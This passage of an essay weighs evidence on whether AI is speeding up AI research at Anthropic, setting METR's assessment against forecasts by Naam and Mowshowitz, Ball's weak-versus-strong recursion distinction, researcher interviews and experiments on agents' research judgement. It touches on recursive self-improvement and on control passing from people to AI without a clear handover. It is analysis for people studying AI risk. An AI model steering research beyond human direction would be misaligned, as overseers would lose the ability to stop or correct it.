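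Six weeks before METR published, Naam (2026) argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He expected AI to improve faster than almost any other technology but saw no sign that progress was accelerating. He thought companies needed exponentially more resources, and perhaps better AI as well, to maintain the current pace.

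Naam's last point implies that a steady trend is compatible with AI already helping a good deal, if that help only just offsets the rising difficulty of research. For example, if research gets 20% harder in a year and AI makes researchers 20% more productive, the pace stays the same, although it would have fallen without AI.

His estimate also implies that AI has helped rather little. The growth model of Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration at a 15% increase in research effort for each point on the index. Feedback five to ten times too weak would mean an increase of 1.5% to 3% per point. Over the 16 points covered by Anthropic's earlier staff survey, that comes to

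1.015¹⁶ ≈ 1.3 to 1.03¹⁶ ≈ 1.6

times the effort, compared with the fourfold gain that the staff reported.

METR's assessment weakens Naam's argument from the trend, because he did not have the scores for the unreleased models. If ideas are getting harder to find, doubling the pace takes more than twice the effort, so AI may be helping more than he thought. His broader claim could still be right, since the feedback could double the pace but be too weak to double it again, particularly if companies cannot keep increasing their spending. Naam says that he could be wrong and that better data are needed.

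Mowshowitz is much more alarmed. He thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and he quotes a projection by Todd that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The projection extends a trend that has covered only the first 25% of the work. Anthropic presumably gave Claude the easiest parts first, so the rest may take longer.

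METR looked for possible obstacles to progress over the next 12 months, including shortages of data, training compute or compute for experiments, and found no strong evidence of a serious one. But their view changed several times as they learned more, and they were not confident in their final view. Anthropic removed this analysis from the public version, which is particularly unfortunate because this evidence would help most in deciding between Naam and Mowshowitz.

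### Weak and strong recursion

Ball clarifies part of this argument by distinguishing weak from strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input to making more and better versions of itself. Smiths used iron tools to make more iron, railways carried the rails for new railways, and programmers write software with software. In strong recursion, a technology plans and develops its successor by itself. Ball thinks this has never happened, even with people, who pass on what they know to their children but do not design better brains for them.

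He reads METR's assessment as good evidence of weak recursion and almost no evidence of the strong kind. Its main finding is about well-specified tasks, and he suspects that human researchers usually specify them, to serve goals set by managers. METR's interviews support this suspicion. Staff said that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people, though there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. According to McCandlish's summary, METR found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

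Yampolskiy uses "strong" differently, to mean self-improvement that improves the ability to improve. If each model makes Anthropic better at developing the next one while people stay in charge, the company's progress could be strong in his sense but weak in Ball's. It would still count as recursive self-improvement.

Ball's distinction matters a lot for control, because people who still direct the research can stop it, but it is less useful for predicting speed. Iron did not set off an explosion, but ironmaking also needed ore, fuel and smiths, and better iron did not make smiths smarter. AI does some of the thinking in AI research, and it can take over more as it improves. Ball accepts that weak recursion could soon bring faster progress than anyone has seen. Whether that progress levels off depends on how much of the work still has to wait for people, and that share could shrink gradually,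 with no particular day on which anyone hands over control.

Severin Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected agents to develop from assistants into autonomous developers, but they disagreed about what would happen after that. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at companies. Company researchers know more about unreleased systems, but they often chose to work there because they already expected AI to be transformative, so it is hard to know which group to trust more. The sample is small, and the interviews took place before the speed-up that METR measured.

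### Is judgement the missing part?

The speed-up at Anthropic happened without a theory of human cognition. Its models learned from human writing and reinforcement learning, then helped people improve the next models, much as AlphaEvolve helped to train Gemini. If METR is roughly right, Allen and Greaves were wrong to think that AI could not contribute much to research until scientists had explained how people think. But people still choose most of the problems and decide which results to believe, and an explosion might not happen until AI can do both.

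Kirgis and colleagues tested this part of research directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on research questions from two machine-learning papers that had not yet been published, so the agents could not have memorised the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome.

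Two papers are a small sample, and authors may be hard to please when someone else answers their own question. Newer models may also do better. But the agents could carry out research more reliably than they could judge its quality, which fits what METR and OpenAI found.

This judgement may depend on something in human thought that today's learning systems lack, such as the flexibility that Allen and Greaves wanted science to explain. A researcher needs it when she decides that a surprising result is probably a bug, or that a dull one is worth six more months of work, and she usually can't explain how she knows. If nobody can describe the skill or recognise it reliably, it is hard to see how anyone could train a machine to have it.

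But the same was once true of judging a Go position, and AlphaGo Zero learned to do that from the results of its own games. Researchers also acquire judgement without a theory of it, by learning from supervisors, other people's papers and their own failures. Language models have already been trained on the papers, and agents at AI companies now produce detailed records of failed experiments, which journals seldom publish. Claude's improvement on loosely specified coding tasks is some evidence that models can learn to handle vague instructions, although software written from a vague request is still much easier to judge than a research programme.

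Research results can also act as a verifier. If an agent predicts that a new training method will work at large scale, the company can eventually test it. But such tests are slow and expensive. AlphaGo Zero had the results of 4.9 million games, while a company that ran 100 large training experiments a year would need 49,000 years to collect as many results.

Good human researchers develop their judgement over perhaps a few dozen projects. If AI systems lack some part of human cognition, it may be this ability to learn so much from so few examples, which would fit Byrnes's suggestion that the cortex uses a better learning algorithm. But an AI company might not need to find that algorithm if small experiments predict the results of large ones well enough, because its agents could run millions of small experiments and learn from those. When small experiments don't predict the results of large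 ones, as with methods that only help very large models, the agents would still depend on the few large experiments and on the people who have learned to interpret them.
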